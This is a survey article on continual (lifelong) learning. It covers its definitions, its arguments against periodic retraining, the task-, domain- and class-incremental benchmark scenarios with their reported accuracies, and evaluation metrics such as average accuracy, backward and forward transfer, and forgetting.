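# Continual (Lifelong) Learning Systems and How They Are Evaluated

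## What continual learning is and how it differs from training once

Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that keep learning from a stream of changing data after their initial training, while retaining the abilities they already have. Engineers train most machine-learning models only once, on a fixed dataset, and run them unchanged until they are replaced. A fraud detector built this way doesn't learn from the transactions it processes.

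The idea developed in robotics. Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, described a robot that faces a collection of tasks over its lifetime and can carry general-purpose knowledge from one to the next. Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Lifelong Robot Learning*, tested two versions of this idea on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, which had to navigate unknown indoor spaces and to find and fetch an object. They wanted the robot to learn faster, because one that has already learned the regularities of its own body and surroundings needs less practice on the next task. Later research on neural networks focused more on the loss of old abilities during new learning. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that researchers have often used "multi-task", "lifelong" and "continual" learning interchangeably.

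### Training once

A model is a function from inputs to outputs whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A small image classifier has thousands of weights, and the largest language models have a trillion or more. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. Training usually uses gradient descent, in which a program works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats. The data distribution is how likely each kind of example is to appear.

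In one-time training, developers collect a dataset and set part of it aside as a test set. They train the model on the rest by gradient descent until the loss stops improving, then measure its performance on the test set. If the score is good enough, they freeze the weights and deploy the model. The test score predicts performance after deployment only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the collected ones. For example, a spam filter's score on last year's mail becomes out of date when the mail changes, and the filter cannot adapt because its weights are frozen.

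Language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word (a "token") in a text, go through more stages. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, describe three. Pre-training runs over books, websites and papers and minimises

−(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

the average surprise of the model at each of the T tokens given those before it. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, here instructions paired with good responses. In the last stage developers adjust the model to human preferences, often through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and changes so as to earn more of it. After all this the weights freeze, so the whole sequence is still one-time training. What a user types afterwards enters the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once. Text in the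 window can change the answers a great deal (in-context learning), but the weights stay as they were.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the same practice in reinforcement learning "train-then-fix". One of their examples is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It could stop learning before the match because the rules of Go are fixed.

### What continual learning adds

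The usual formal version replaces the single dataset with a sequence of tasks, where a task is one block of data: a set of classes, a domain, a period of time. In the formulation that Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, give, task k has its own distribution Dₖ and loss Lₖ. At step k the learner updates its weights on data from task k, while the data from earlier tasks are out of reach or available only in part. The objective nevertheless covers everything so far. The learner should keep

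E₁[L₁] + E₂[L₂] + … + Eₖ[Lₖ]

low, where Eᵢ[Lᵢ] is the average loss on fresh examples from task i. The sum has k terms, and the learner has full data for only the last of them. That mismatch is what makes the problem hard.

Many real systems have no clean sequence of tasks, so a looser definition fits them better. A system learns continually if it receives data over time from a changing source, if what it takes from those data persists and changes its later behaviour, and if it keeps its earlier abilities as far as they are still useful. A system can keep its earlier abilities to varying degrees, but whether what it takes from the data persists is closer to a yes-or-no question, and Hou and colleagues use this to separate learning from computation. A model that searches through a thousand candidate solutions to one problem has learned nothing if it starts the next problem from the same state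 as before.

Several neighbouring fields share parts of this definition. Online learning updates a model after each example or small batch. The term refers to how often the model updates, so the data may come from a distribution that never changes, and a continual learner may instead update in large blocks. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, treat online updating as a separate requirement from the absence of task labels and the absence of resets, and point out that none of these implies another. Transfer learning uses training on one problem to do better on a second, and it doesn't matter if the model loses its skill at the first. In multi-task learning, developers have the data for all tasks at once and train on it together. Continual-learning researchers call this joint training and use it as a reference for what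 their own systems could reach. Meta-learning trains a system on many problems so that it can learn a new one from few examples, and this training may finish before the system is put into use.

Retrieval is the technique most often confused with continual learning today. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and places the relevant passages in a language model's context window. The answers stay current as long as someone updates the collection, but neither the model nor the search program has to learn anything.

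### From occasional retraining to continuous updating

Between a model that never changes and one that changes with every example lie several arrangements that engineers use routinely.

| Arrangement | What starts an update |
|---|---|
| Manual retraining | An engineer decides that the model is out of date |
| Scheduled retraining | The calendar: every night, every quarter |
| Triggered retraining | Measured performance falls below a set threshold |
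| Continuous updating | The arrival of new data |

Behdin and colleagues describe performance under triggered retraining as a repeating pattern of slow decline and sharp recovery. They would prefer a learner that decides for itself when and how to update. Yet they grant that periodic retraining is also a learning rule, and that it can amount to genuine continual adaptation when the system triggers it internally. They object to pipelines in which people must decide the timing and direction of every update. In practice, the boundary between retraining and continual learning is hard to draw. The code-completion product Cursor Tab goes through a full cycle of release, data collection and update in one and a half to two hours, which could be called very fast retraining or rather slow continuous learning.

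The schedule also doesn't determine which weights each update starts from. A team can train a new model from random weights on all the data, or it can start from the old weights. The model itself carries something forward only in the second case.

### Three hard cases

Operators might retrain a spam filter every night. If they start from the previous night's weights and train on the day's mail, the filter is a continual learner by any definition. If they instead train from scratch on the whole archive, each model starts without anything the last one learned, and old abilities persist only because the old mail is still in the training data. The service as a whole still adapts and keeps its old abilities, so it is fair to say that it learns continually even though the model does not.

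Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot with frozen weights is learning continually when it keeps notes on its user. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that it is not. When the interviewer brings up chatbots' memories of their users, Sutton replies only, "Their weights never change." Hou and colleagues, by contrast, count memory, stored skills and editable rules as places where learning can accumulate. Some evidence supports their view. *Learning on the Job* (2026) paired frozen language models with a memory that distils each episode of work into written rules. Success rates rose as the memory filled, but stayed flat when the same models used a fixed document store. Those systems improved with experience, and it seems unreasonable to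 deny that this is learning because the improvement was stored as text. It is still different from changing the weights, so anyone making a claim about such a system should specify which part changed.

A frozen model with web search is the easiest of these cases. It can report this morning's news, but its own state doesn't change between questions, so anything new in its answers comes from other people's updates to the web. If it could save what it found and reuse it later, it would be the same case as the note-keeping chatbot.

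### A formal definition

The most careful definition comes from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines an agent as a function λ that takes the whole history of actions and observations so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The designer picks a set of such functions, called a basis, such as all possible weight settings of a particular neural network. A learning rule selects a member of the basis after each new experience. Gradient descent is a learning rule because it moves from one weight setting to another.

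Such an agent either can settle or never does. It can settle if there is some history h that could really occur, and some member b of the basis, such that

λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′.

From that point on, the agent behaves exactly as b would. If no such history exists, the agent is a continual learning agent relative to the basis. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all of its best agents are continual learning agents or, in the paper's informal version, if "the best agents never stop learning".

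Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small grid world that switches among ten sets of rules, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Each set has its own best way of acting, and the agent cannot see which set is in force. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. One kept a constant step size, so it continued to adapt, while the other shrank its step size towards zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that kept adapting earned more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

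Under this definition, whether an agent or a problem counts as continual depends on the choice of basis, as its inventors point out. They conjecture that any definition involving convergence will need some such arbitrary reference point, and argue that in practice hardware and architecture narrow the choice. This helps explain the disagreement over the note-keeping chatbot. If the basis consists of weight settings, the chatbot stopped learning when it was released, but if each member of the basis is a model together with a fixed set of notes, the chatbot may go on switching between members for as long as its notes change. Sutton and his opponents can therefore choose different bases even if they agree on all the facts.

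The definition also does not require an agent to retain what it has learned. An agent that alternated forever between two useless policies would never settle on one, so it would count as a continual learning agent. Performance matters only in the definition's condition on the best agents, and old skills matter only where they will earn reward again. Evaluating a system therefore requires separate measures of what it has retained.

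### The case for continual learning

The most practical reason for continual learning is that retraining a large model takes too much computation to repeat every time a few facts change. *Continual Learning* (2023) cites large models that, as early as 2021, had taken more than 10,000 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day).

Retraining on everything also requires that all the earlier data still be available. Chen and colleagues list storage and unresolved privacy concerns among the problems with keeping raw examples. A hospital may have to delete records, and a phone may not have room for old data.

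A system also runs on old information between retrainings, and Behdin and colleagues name four kinds of change that can happen in the meantime. The environment may change by itself, the system's own actions may change it (a recommender alters its users' tastes), the owners may revise their goals, or situations may arise that the training never included. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed adds that updates pooled from many users are a poor way to teach a model one person's particular wishes.

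Unlike the earlier premises, the last one would still hold if computing were free and instantaneous and storage unlimited. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Amii (2023), the Alberta research institute, summarises the consequence: the agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data, so it has to approximate. An approximation fitted to the part of the world the agent is in now will work better there than one fitted to the whole world, so the approximation has to change as the agent moves on.

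Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalized the big world hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, its environment, which remains bigger than the agent however much the agent grows. In their setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. But this result depends on an objective they call interactivity, which rewards an agent for behaviour that becomes more complex while staying predictable from its past. That objective already favours continued adaptation, so the result does not automatically apply to an agent with an ordinary task. Some tasks eventually leave an agent with nothing more to learn. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a program that has provably solved checkers.

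*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues. If the rival hypothesis holds, training on a rich enough range of simulated worlds would probably converge on the function that generates reality, and the resulting agent would cope with the real world without further training. This would weaken the case for relearning general skills. It would weaken the case for learning particular facts much less, since no representation of the world contains next month's prices.

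### The case for periodic retraining

Many engineers retrain from scratch despite these arguments, with good reason. When every old example is in the training set, the loss counts mistakes on old examples as heavily as mistakes on new ones, so the model has no special tendency to forget. The team can also test the finished model, compare it with the last one and go back if it is worse. Behdin and colleagues consider a related safety argument, that a fixed policy can be tested exhaustively before release. They reply that fixed policies degrade as the world changes or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. A fixed policy therefore needs replacing from time to time, but scheduled retraining, with a full round of tests before each release, would meet that need without the policy having to replace itself.

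The case for retraining from scratch is weaker than it was, because reusing an old model can take less computation. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) acknowledges that companies often prefer to start from scratch to avoid losing performance. Its modified training procedure began from the old model and matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch with 2.7 times less computation. This is a good argument for reusing old weights, but it concerns cases where the old data are still available, so it offers little to the hospital that had to delete its records.

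Behdin and colleagues recommend continual learning when a system receives continuing feedback on its performance, that performance declines without intervention, and periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If retraining is cheap, the archives are complete and the task changes slowly, the last condition is not met, and a nightly or quarterly rebuild is probably the better choice.

### Stability and plasticity

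Starting from old weights brings a difficulty that starting afresh avoids, because the same weights have to serve both the old material and the new. Suppose a learner takes one small gradient step of size η on new data. To a first approximation the loss on the old data changes by

−η (g_old · g_new),

where g_old and g_new are the gradients of the two losses and the dot is their inner product. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the step helps on both. If they point in opposing directions, the step that improves the new task damages the old one. Smaller steps do less damage and also teach less.

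Researchers call this the conflict between stability, keeping what the system has learned, and plasticity, being able to learn something new. Meinert and colleagues connect it with two opposite failures: catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old abilities, and loss of plasticity, in which changes from earlier learning gradually reduce the system's ability to learn at all. They also list some easy ways to avoid the conflict without resolving it. A system can stop updating, which makes it perfectly stable but leaves it with no plasticity. It can also replay its entire past or add a separate model for every task, but then its storage and computation grow without end, so a claim to have resolved the conflict means little unless it comes with a limit on both.

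Learning does not always involve this conflict. Hou and colleagues mention the Bayesian view, in which a learner's beliefs after one task become its starting beliefs for the next. If a learner could do this calculation exactly, with a fixed set of possible explanations and an unchanging truth behind the data, the order of the tasks would not matter and the learner would lose nothing. Neural networks only approximate the calculation, using a limited number of weights.

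What is true can also change, and perfect stability would then be a flaw. Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk. Over two or three years they relearn to walk by watching their feet, which means giving up a way of walking that had worked for decades.

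## The scenarios in which continual learners are tested

In the late 2010s, published results on continual learning often contradicted one another. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that slows changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, did well in some papers and failed badly in others. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) found that the difficulty of an experiment depended heavily on whether the model was given the identity of each example's task at test time. Even if two papers trained on the same sequence of tasks, their results weren't comparable if only one provided this information.

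### One dataset, three questions

Most researchers now use the classification from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022). Let x be an input, c the task it came from, and y its label within that task. The three scenarios differ in the function the model has to learn.

| Scenario | Function | Does the model know the task at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | (x, c) → y | Yes |
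| Domain-incremental | x → y | No, and it need not work it out |
| Class-incremental | x → (c, y) | No, and it must work it out |

Learning several musical instruments is task-incremental because a player always knows which one they are playing. Learning to drive in different weather is domain-incremental because the possible actions stay the same while the view through the windscreen changes. Learning is class-incremental when a system learns about cats and dogs, later learns about cows and horses, and then has to tell a cat from a cow.

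The usual example is Split MNIST, introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017). MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs and treats each pair as a task. The model trains on 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Suppose the model has finished all five tasks and the test image is a 7.

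In the task-incremental version, the model receives an image of a 7, is told that the digit is either a 6 or a 7, and only has to choose between those two. In the domain-incremental version, it receives only the image and must say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. The right answer is "second", as it would be for a 1, 3, 5 or 9, so the model is in effect deciding whether the digit is odd or even. In the class-incremental version, it also receives only the image, but must identify the digit as a 7 out of ten possible digits.

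Networks for the task-incremental version usually have a separate set of output units, called a head, for each task. Many papers therefore call tests "multi-headed" or "single-headed", although these terms describe the network's design rather than the test conditions. A network can also use the task label outside its output layer. In the supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* (2022), switching off a different random 60% of the hidden units for each task worked better than separate heads on Permuted MNIST, raising the accuracy of plain sequential training from 79.3% to 90.6%.

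### What the scenario does to the scores

Van de Ven and colleagues compared twelve methods across the scenarios. The table gives the final accuracy on Split MNIST, averaged over all five tasks and 20 runs. "Replay" refers to the simplest kind, which stored 100 examples per class and mixed them into later training.

| Split MNIST, % correct | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
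|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A network that classified the last pair of digits perfectly would score 20% in the class-incremental version if it got every earlier digit wrong, and 60% in the domain-incremental version if it guessed on the other four pairs. Sequential training (the first row) scored almost exactly these figures, and EWC barely improved on them. A paper that tested EWC only in the task-incremental version would have reported a near-perfect result.

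The high scores in the task-incremental column are easy to achieve because the model always knows the task. Its designer can divide the available weights into five small networks and train one on each pair, which eliminates forgetting. That arrangement scored 99.6%, more than either EWC or replay. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that a task-incremental test should instead measure whether tasks help one another, or whether sharing weights saves computation, since preventing forgetting is trivial.

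### Why class-incremental learning is hardest

Part of the explanation lies in how classifiers train. The network computes a score z for every class and turns the scores into probabilities,

p(o) = exp(z_o) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Training minimises −log p(o), where o is the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of any wrong class j is p(j), which is always positive, so each training step pushes that score down. While the network trains on 8 and 9, the digits 0 to 7 are wrong for every image. With no images of older digits to raise their scores again, the network ends up answering 8 or 9 for everything. With separate heads, the loss does not push down the older digits' scores, because the softmax includes only the two units for the current pair.

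Even a network that forgot nothing would have trouble distinguishing digits from different tasks, because it never saw them together. It might learn to tell 0 from 1 in one task and 2 from 3 in the next, but never 1 from 2. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that methods like EWC fail here because they preserve the distinctions the network has learned, while the test also requires distinctions it never learned. Replay lets the network learn these by mixing old digits with new ones during training.

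A model can also compare classes later, when it classifies an image. One method in the study, the generative classifier, learns a separate model of what each class looks like and chooses the class whose model fits the image best. It never trains on two classes together and stores no images, yet it reached 93.8% on class-incremental Split MNIST. This result supports the explanation, although the method used extra network capacity.

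Under joint training, where all the data is available at once, the class-incremental question was about as easy as the domain-incremental one (98.2% against 98.6%), although it had ten possible answers instead of two. Most of the difference between these scenarios therefore comes from learning the classes one after another.

### Permuted MNIST

Every task in Permuted MNIST uses all ten digits. For each new task, the experimenter draws a random permutation of the pixels and applies it to every image. People cannot read the scrambled digits, but a network without built-in assumptions about the layout of images can learn each version as easily as the original. Researchers can also make as many tasks as they like. The test is most naturally domain-incremental, with the model identifying the digit without knowing the permutation. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) also describes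 a class-incremental variant in which each digit under each permutation counts as a separate class, so ten permutations make a hundred classes.

EWC does well on Permuted MNIST. In the supplement to *Three types of incremental learning*, it scored 94.3% on the domain-incremental version with ten permutations, compared with 78.9% for plain sequential training and 93.6% for replay with ten stored examples per class. But it scored 63.0% on Split MNIST in the same scenario, so the scenario alone is not enough to predict whether a method will work.

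In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) argue that Permuted MNIST gives a network an easier start on each new task than the world usually does. The scrambled images look like nothing the network has seen, so it starts each task uncertain. New situations in the world usually resemble old ones, so a network tends to start with confident mistakes, which make learning harder. Farquhar and Gal compare the benchmark to a Mars rover whose sensors someone randomly rewires whenever it reaches new ground. They also note that its inventors originally designed it to test whether networks form high-level concepts that they can reattach to rearranged pixels.

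Permuted MNIST can show whether a method protects old weights over a long run of nearly unrelated tasks. It is a poor test of transfer because the tasks share little that could transfer. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) took advantage of this by also scrambling the labels and repeating the first permutation in every second task. Because the permutations have so little in common, a learner that does better on the repeated one is probably remembering it.

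### Split CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes. Split CIFAR-100 usually divides these classes into ten tasks of ten. Van de Ven and colleagues began their experiments with a network whose lower layers were pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset, and kept those layers frozen.

| Split CIFAR-100, % correct | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
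|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The pattern on Split CIFAR-100 is the same as on Split MNIST, but replay falls well short of joint training, so the benchmark leaves room to tell good methods apart. It also shows which methods work only on simple images. One form of replay, which trains a second network to generate imitations of old images instead of storing real ones, scored 90.4% on class-incremental Split MNIST but 9.7% on Split CIFAR-100. In the task-incremental version of Split CIFAR-100, only two of the other eight methods beat separate small networks, which scored 76.8%.

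The domain-incremental column deserves less trust. The experimenters used ten output units for all hundred classes, so each unit stands for ten classes that share only their position in a list. Joint training did worse at choosing among these ten units than at naming one of the hundred classes. Van de Ven and colleagues concede that datasets divided by class are a less natural fit for this scenario. The photographs also have no order in time and no recurring objects, so Split CIFAR-100 cannot test how a learner performs when it sees the same object again under new conditions.

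### CORe50

Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017), in *CORe50*, built a dataset for that purpose. They filmed 50 household objects, such as cups, scissors and remote controls, in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting, three of them outdoors. In each session an operator held every object at arm's length and turned it in front of the camera for 15 seconds. The result was about 165,000 images. Three sessions serve as the test set and the other eight supply the training data, which arrive in one of three ways:

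- With new instances, each batch is one session containing all 50 objects, so the model sees familiar objects in new surroundings.
- With new classes, the first batch contains ten objects and each of the following eight contains five more.
- With new instances and classes, the data arrive in 79 small batches, and an object may come back in a different session.

The first two scenarios roughly match domain-incremental and class-incremental learning. When every batch contained all the objects, continuing to train on each new batch came close to the accuracy of retraining on all the data so far, provided the experimenters tuned the learning rate and stopped early enough. When each batch brought new objects, the model trained this way forgot the old ones completely. In the 79-batch version, the better method that Lomonaco and Maltoni proposed reached only about half the accuracy of retraining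 on everything.

The contrast suggests that much of the forgetting in other benchmarks comes from old material never returning. However, a low score on CORe50 can reflect hard images as much as forgetting. Its test sessions have backgrounds absent from training, and even ordinary training on all the data at once reached only 66% and 69% accuracy with the two networks in the study. Lomonaco and Maltoni therefore recommend judging a method by how far its accuracy falls below that of retraining on everything, rather than by the accuracy itself. The videos are also staged, and the experimenters shuffled the batches, so their order doesn't show how a real environment changes.

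### Streams without announced tasks

In the experiments so far, the experimenter signals to the learner when one task ends and the next begins, at least during training. EWC and similar methods need this signal because they stop at the end of each task to record which weights matter. Clear boundaries also let the experimenter shuffle the data within a task, so that each small batch is representative of that task.

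*Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018) removed both aids. Its learner receives a few consecutive examples at a time from a source that may change suddenly or gradually, without warning. The learner tracks the average and variance of its recent losses. When both fall below set thresholds, it treats the current material as learned and records which weights matter. It does this again only after the loss has risen clearly above that plateau and settled once more.

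In one test, a network learned to tell actors apart from six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, shown in order, while an annotator indicated whether two successive tracks of a face showed the same person. With ordinary training, accuracy rose at first but began to fall after the third episode. With the task-free method, accuracy kept rising, and the network ended as accurate as one that had seen the same footage once in shuffled order. Joint training with many passes over the footage did 8% better, probably because of the repetition, since shuffling alone gave no advantage. Aljundi and colleagues report that protecting earlier learning sometimes slowed adaptation to new data.

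In 2019 van de Ven and Tolias had written that their three scenarios no longer applied once the boundaries disappeared. The 2022 version repairs this by separating what can change from how it changes. Observation i at step t comes from a mixture

Σ_c p_c(t, i) · D_c,

where D_c is the distribution for task c and p_c(t, i) is the probability of drawing from it. A clean sequence is the special case in which one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. If the probabilities shift slowly, the tasks fade into each other, and a task returns when its probability rises again. The three questions about the output remain the same.

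The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* tests learners without sharp task boundaries, using a version of Split MNIST in which each pair of digits fades in over 1,000 steps, appears alone for 1,000 and fades out over another 1,000, with the first pair returning at the end. In the class-incremental scenario, plain sequential training scored 43.1%, more than twice its score with sharp boundaries, and replay scored 93.9%. A method related to EWC did no better than plain training. The comparison omits EWC because, without boundaries, it would have had to recalculate the importance of its weights every 100 steps, which would take a lot of computation.

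### One pass over the data

Most of the accuracies above also depend on training on the same examples repeatedly. In the Split MNIST experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, the network trained on each pair of digits for 2,000 steps of 128 images, so it processed each of the roughly 12,000 images about 21 times. On Split CIFAR-100, it processed each image about 256 times. A system that learns from a live stream may receive each example only once.

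In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish offline from online continual learning. In the offline setting, the learner has the whole dataset for a task and can go through it any number of times. In the online setting, the data arrive in small batches of perhaps ten examples, and the learner updates on each batch before moving on, so it can forget a task's early batches while still learning the later ones. This definition of online learning is stricter than the general one, which only requires frequent updates. A single pass can still include repeated training on the same data. Aljundi and colleagues, for example, took between two and fifteen gradient steps on each group of faces before moving on.

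Single-pass scores are harder to interpret because a learner that never mastered a task can finish with the same accuracy as one that mastered it and then forgot it. Joint training limited to one pass, like the shuffled run in the television experiment, helps distinguish the two cases.

### Blurred boundaries

In the strict class-incremental setting, each class appears in only one task. *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021) relaxes this in a setting called i-Blurry. N percent of the classes still appear in only one task, while examples of the rest also appear in other tasks, to a degree set by a blur level M. New classes keep arriving, and small numbers of examples from old classes return. The learner sees the data only once and must be able to make predictions at any time.

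Under i-Blurry, every task has the same number of confined and recurring classes. Si-Blurry, introduced in *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (Moon, 2023), varies those numbers at random, which also leaves some classes with very few examples in a task. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) still uses it. *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* (Koh et al., 2023) drops task blocks and lets the frequency of each class rise and fall smoothly or lets classes return periodically.

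Blurring the boundaries between tasks makes a test more realistic, but it can also make it easier. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) varied the overlap between tasks on CIFAR-10, measured by the average number of different classes in each incoming batch. As that number rose from one to five, the accuracy of ordinary replay rose from 23.1% to 34.4%. DER++, a more elaborate form of replay, was behind ordinary replay when classes arrived one at a time (20.3%), ahead at four classes per batch (37.3% against 31.1%), and level at five. A ranking of methods on sharply separated tasks therefore need not hold on a blurred stream, although the exact crossing points may not be reliable because the averages come from only five runs.

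### Cases that fit badly

Suppose a language model that can already use a calculator and a calendar learns to use a booking system. If the user names the booking system in the request, the problem looks task-incremental. If the user only asks for a table on Friday, the model must choose among all the tools it knows, which it learned at different times, and the problem looks class-incremental. Because the output is text in every case, one could also call the whole problem domain-incremental.

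Van de Ven and colleagues allow for such mixtures. In their example, images of digits vary in which digit they show and how far it is rotated, and each can follow a different scenario. The model might have to name any of the ten digits while ignoring the rotation, which makes the task class-incremental for the digit and domain-incremental for the rotation. An evaluator could treat the choice of tool and the wording of requests in the same way.

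Other features of tool use fit these scenarios less well. In the scenarios, each input has one correct label, but a booking might succeed through several sequences of calls. The new tool may also replace an old one. Writing the appointment into the calendar by hand was correct before the change but is a mistake afterwards, so a test that rewarded the model for keeping its old behaviour would penalise correct learning. The most useful result may also be a combination of the old and new tasks, such as checking the calendar before booking, which belongs to neither task alone.

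In a classification benchmark, the experimenter fixes the probabilities p_c(t, i) in advance, and every method receives the same stream. When an agent acts on its surroundings, these probabilities depend on its actions, and therefore on what it has learned. Aljundi and colleagues observed this in a small wheeled robot that learned to avoid collisions while driving around an arena. After a collision on the left, the robot learned from its recent data to turn right more often, and it could forget what it knew about obstacles on the right before it next met one. The continual-learning version reduced its collisions faster.

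Because an agent's movements determine what data it receives, two agents in the same arena will train on different data, and their scores may differ because of where they went as well as how they learn. Forgetting can even correct itself, since a robot that forgets how to handle one wall will soon hit it again and receive new examples. One can still ask whether the agent knows which situation it is in and whether it needs to know, but the answers don't describe how the agent's learning and its data affect each other.

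### Do real systems meet clean sequences of tasks?

Some real applications closely resemble the standard tests. Farquhar and Gal describe a diagnostic system that trains on the patients of one hospital and then moves to another, but the first hospital's records cannot leave the building. This is almost exactly a domain-incremental benchmark with two tasks, because the change is sudden, its timing is known, the old data are unavailable and the possible diagnoses stay the same. Their other examples are less like the standard tests. A model that predicts wind speeds for a turbine passes through seasons that blend into each other and return every year, and a system that selects advertisements receives a continuous flow of data too large to keep.

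Farquhar and Gal propose five requirements for a realistic evaluation: later tasks should resemble earlier ones, all tasks should share the same outputs, the model should not receive task labels at test time, it should not be able to retrain on old tasks without limits, and there should be more than two tasks. Class-incremental Split MNIST meets all five if replay is restricted, even though its images are simple. They conclude that using harder images helps little unless the design of the experiment also changes.

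The standard class-incremental test assumes that old classes stop appearing once new ones arrive, which is true of few applications. A shop that adds products to its recognition system still sells most of the old ones, so images of them keep arriving. Images of a product are more likely to stop completely when it is discontinued, and then the shop may not care whether the system still recognises it. CORe50's mixed batches and i-Blurry model such uses better than Split CIFAR-100 does. *State of Continual Learning in 2026* (2026), a researcher's blog post, lists streams with weak boundaries as a fourth setting and calls it the closest to production.

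Clean sequences are useful mainly because they let researchers change one thing at a time. Experiments on Split MNIST showed that EWC's success depended on the task label because everything else stayed the same, and the same broad families of methods succeeded and failed on the gradually changing version of those digits. A clean sequence is therefore a good way to find out why a method fails. An engineer choosing between two kinds of replay for a shop's cameras would do better to test on recordings from the shop, since the ranking may depend on how often old products reappear.

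## Measuring retention, transfer and new learning

Researchers test a continual learner repeatedly during training because a single test at the end cannot show whether it forgot a task or never learned it. Most of them now use the table of results set out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017).

### The accuracy matrix

Suppose there are T tasks, each with its own test set. Whenever the learner finishes a task, the evaluator tests it on all T tasks, including those it has not trained on yet. The results form an accuracy matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the learner has trained on task i. Row i gives the learner's accuracy on every task at that point, and column j shows how accuracy on task j changes over the course of training.

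Here is an invented example for a learner A with three tasks. Every task has ten classes, so guessing gives 0.10.

| Learner A | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| After task 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| After task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The diagonal (0.90, 0.88, 0.94) shows the score on each task just after training on it. Entries below the diagonal show how well earlier tasks are retained, and entries above it show scores on tasks not yet trained. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute three numbers from the matrix.

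Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (1/T) Σᵢ R(T, i) = (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.94) / 3 = 0.78.

Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score between the end of its own training and the end of the stream. The last task has no later training, so the sum runs from 1 to T − 1:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)] = (−0.30 − 0.08) / 2 = −0.19.

Forward transfer is the learner's average lead over an untrained network on a task it is about to start. With b(i) for the accuracy on task i at random initial weights, and i running from 2 to T,

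FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)] = (0.02 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.04.

This kind of forward transfer is usually small, because the learner has to do well on a task before seeing any of its examples. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected little of it when the learner is told only the task's number. A written description of the task would give the learner more information.

The same three quantities are still used to evaluate much larger systems. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025), a benchmark for agents, reports versions of all three and adds another measure. After each task, it calculates the mean score over the tasks so far, then it averages these means over the whole stream. Learner A's means are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.78, which average 0.86. This is higher than its final mean of 0.78 because it includes the earlier, higher means.

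### Forgetting and intransigence

It is tempting to treat forgetting as backward transfer with the sign changed. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define it differently. They subtract a task's final score from its best earlier score:

f(j) = max R(l, j) − R(T, j), with l running from 1 to T − 1.

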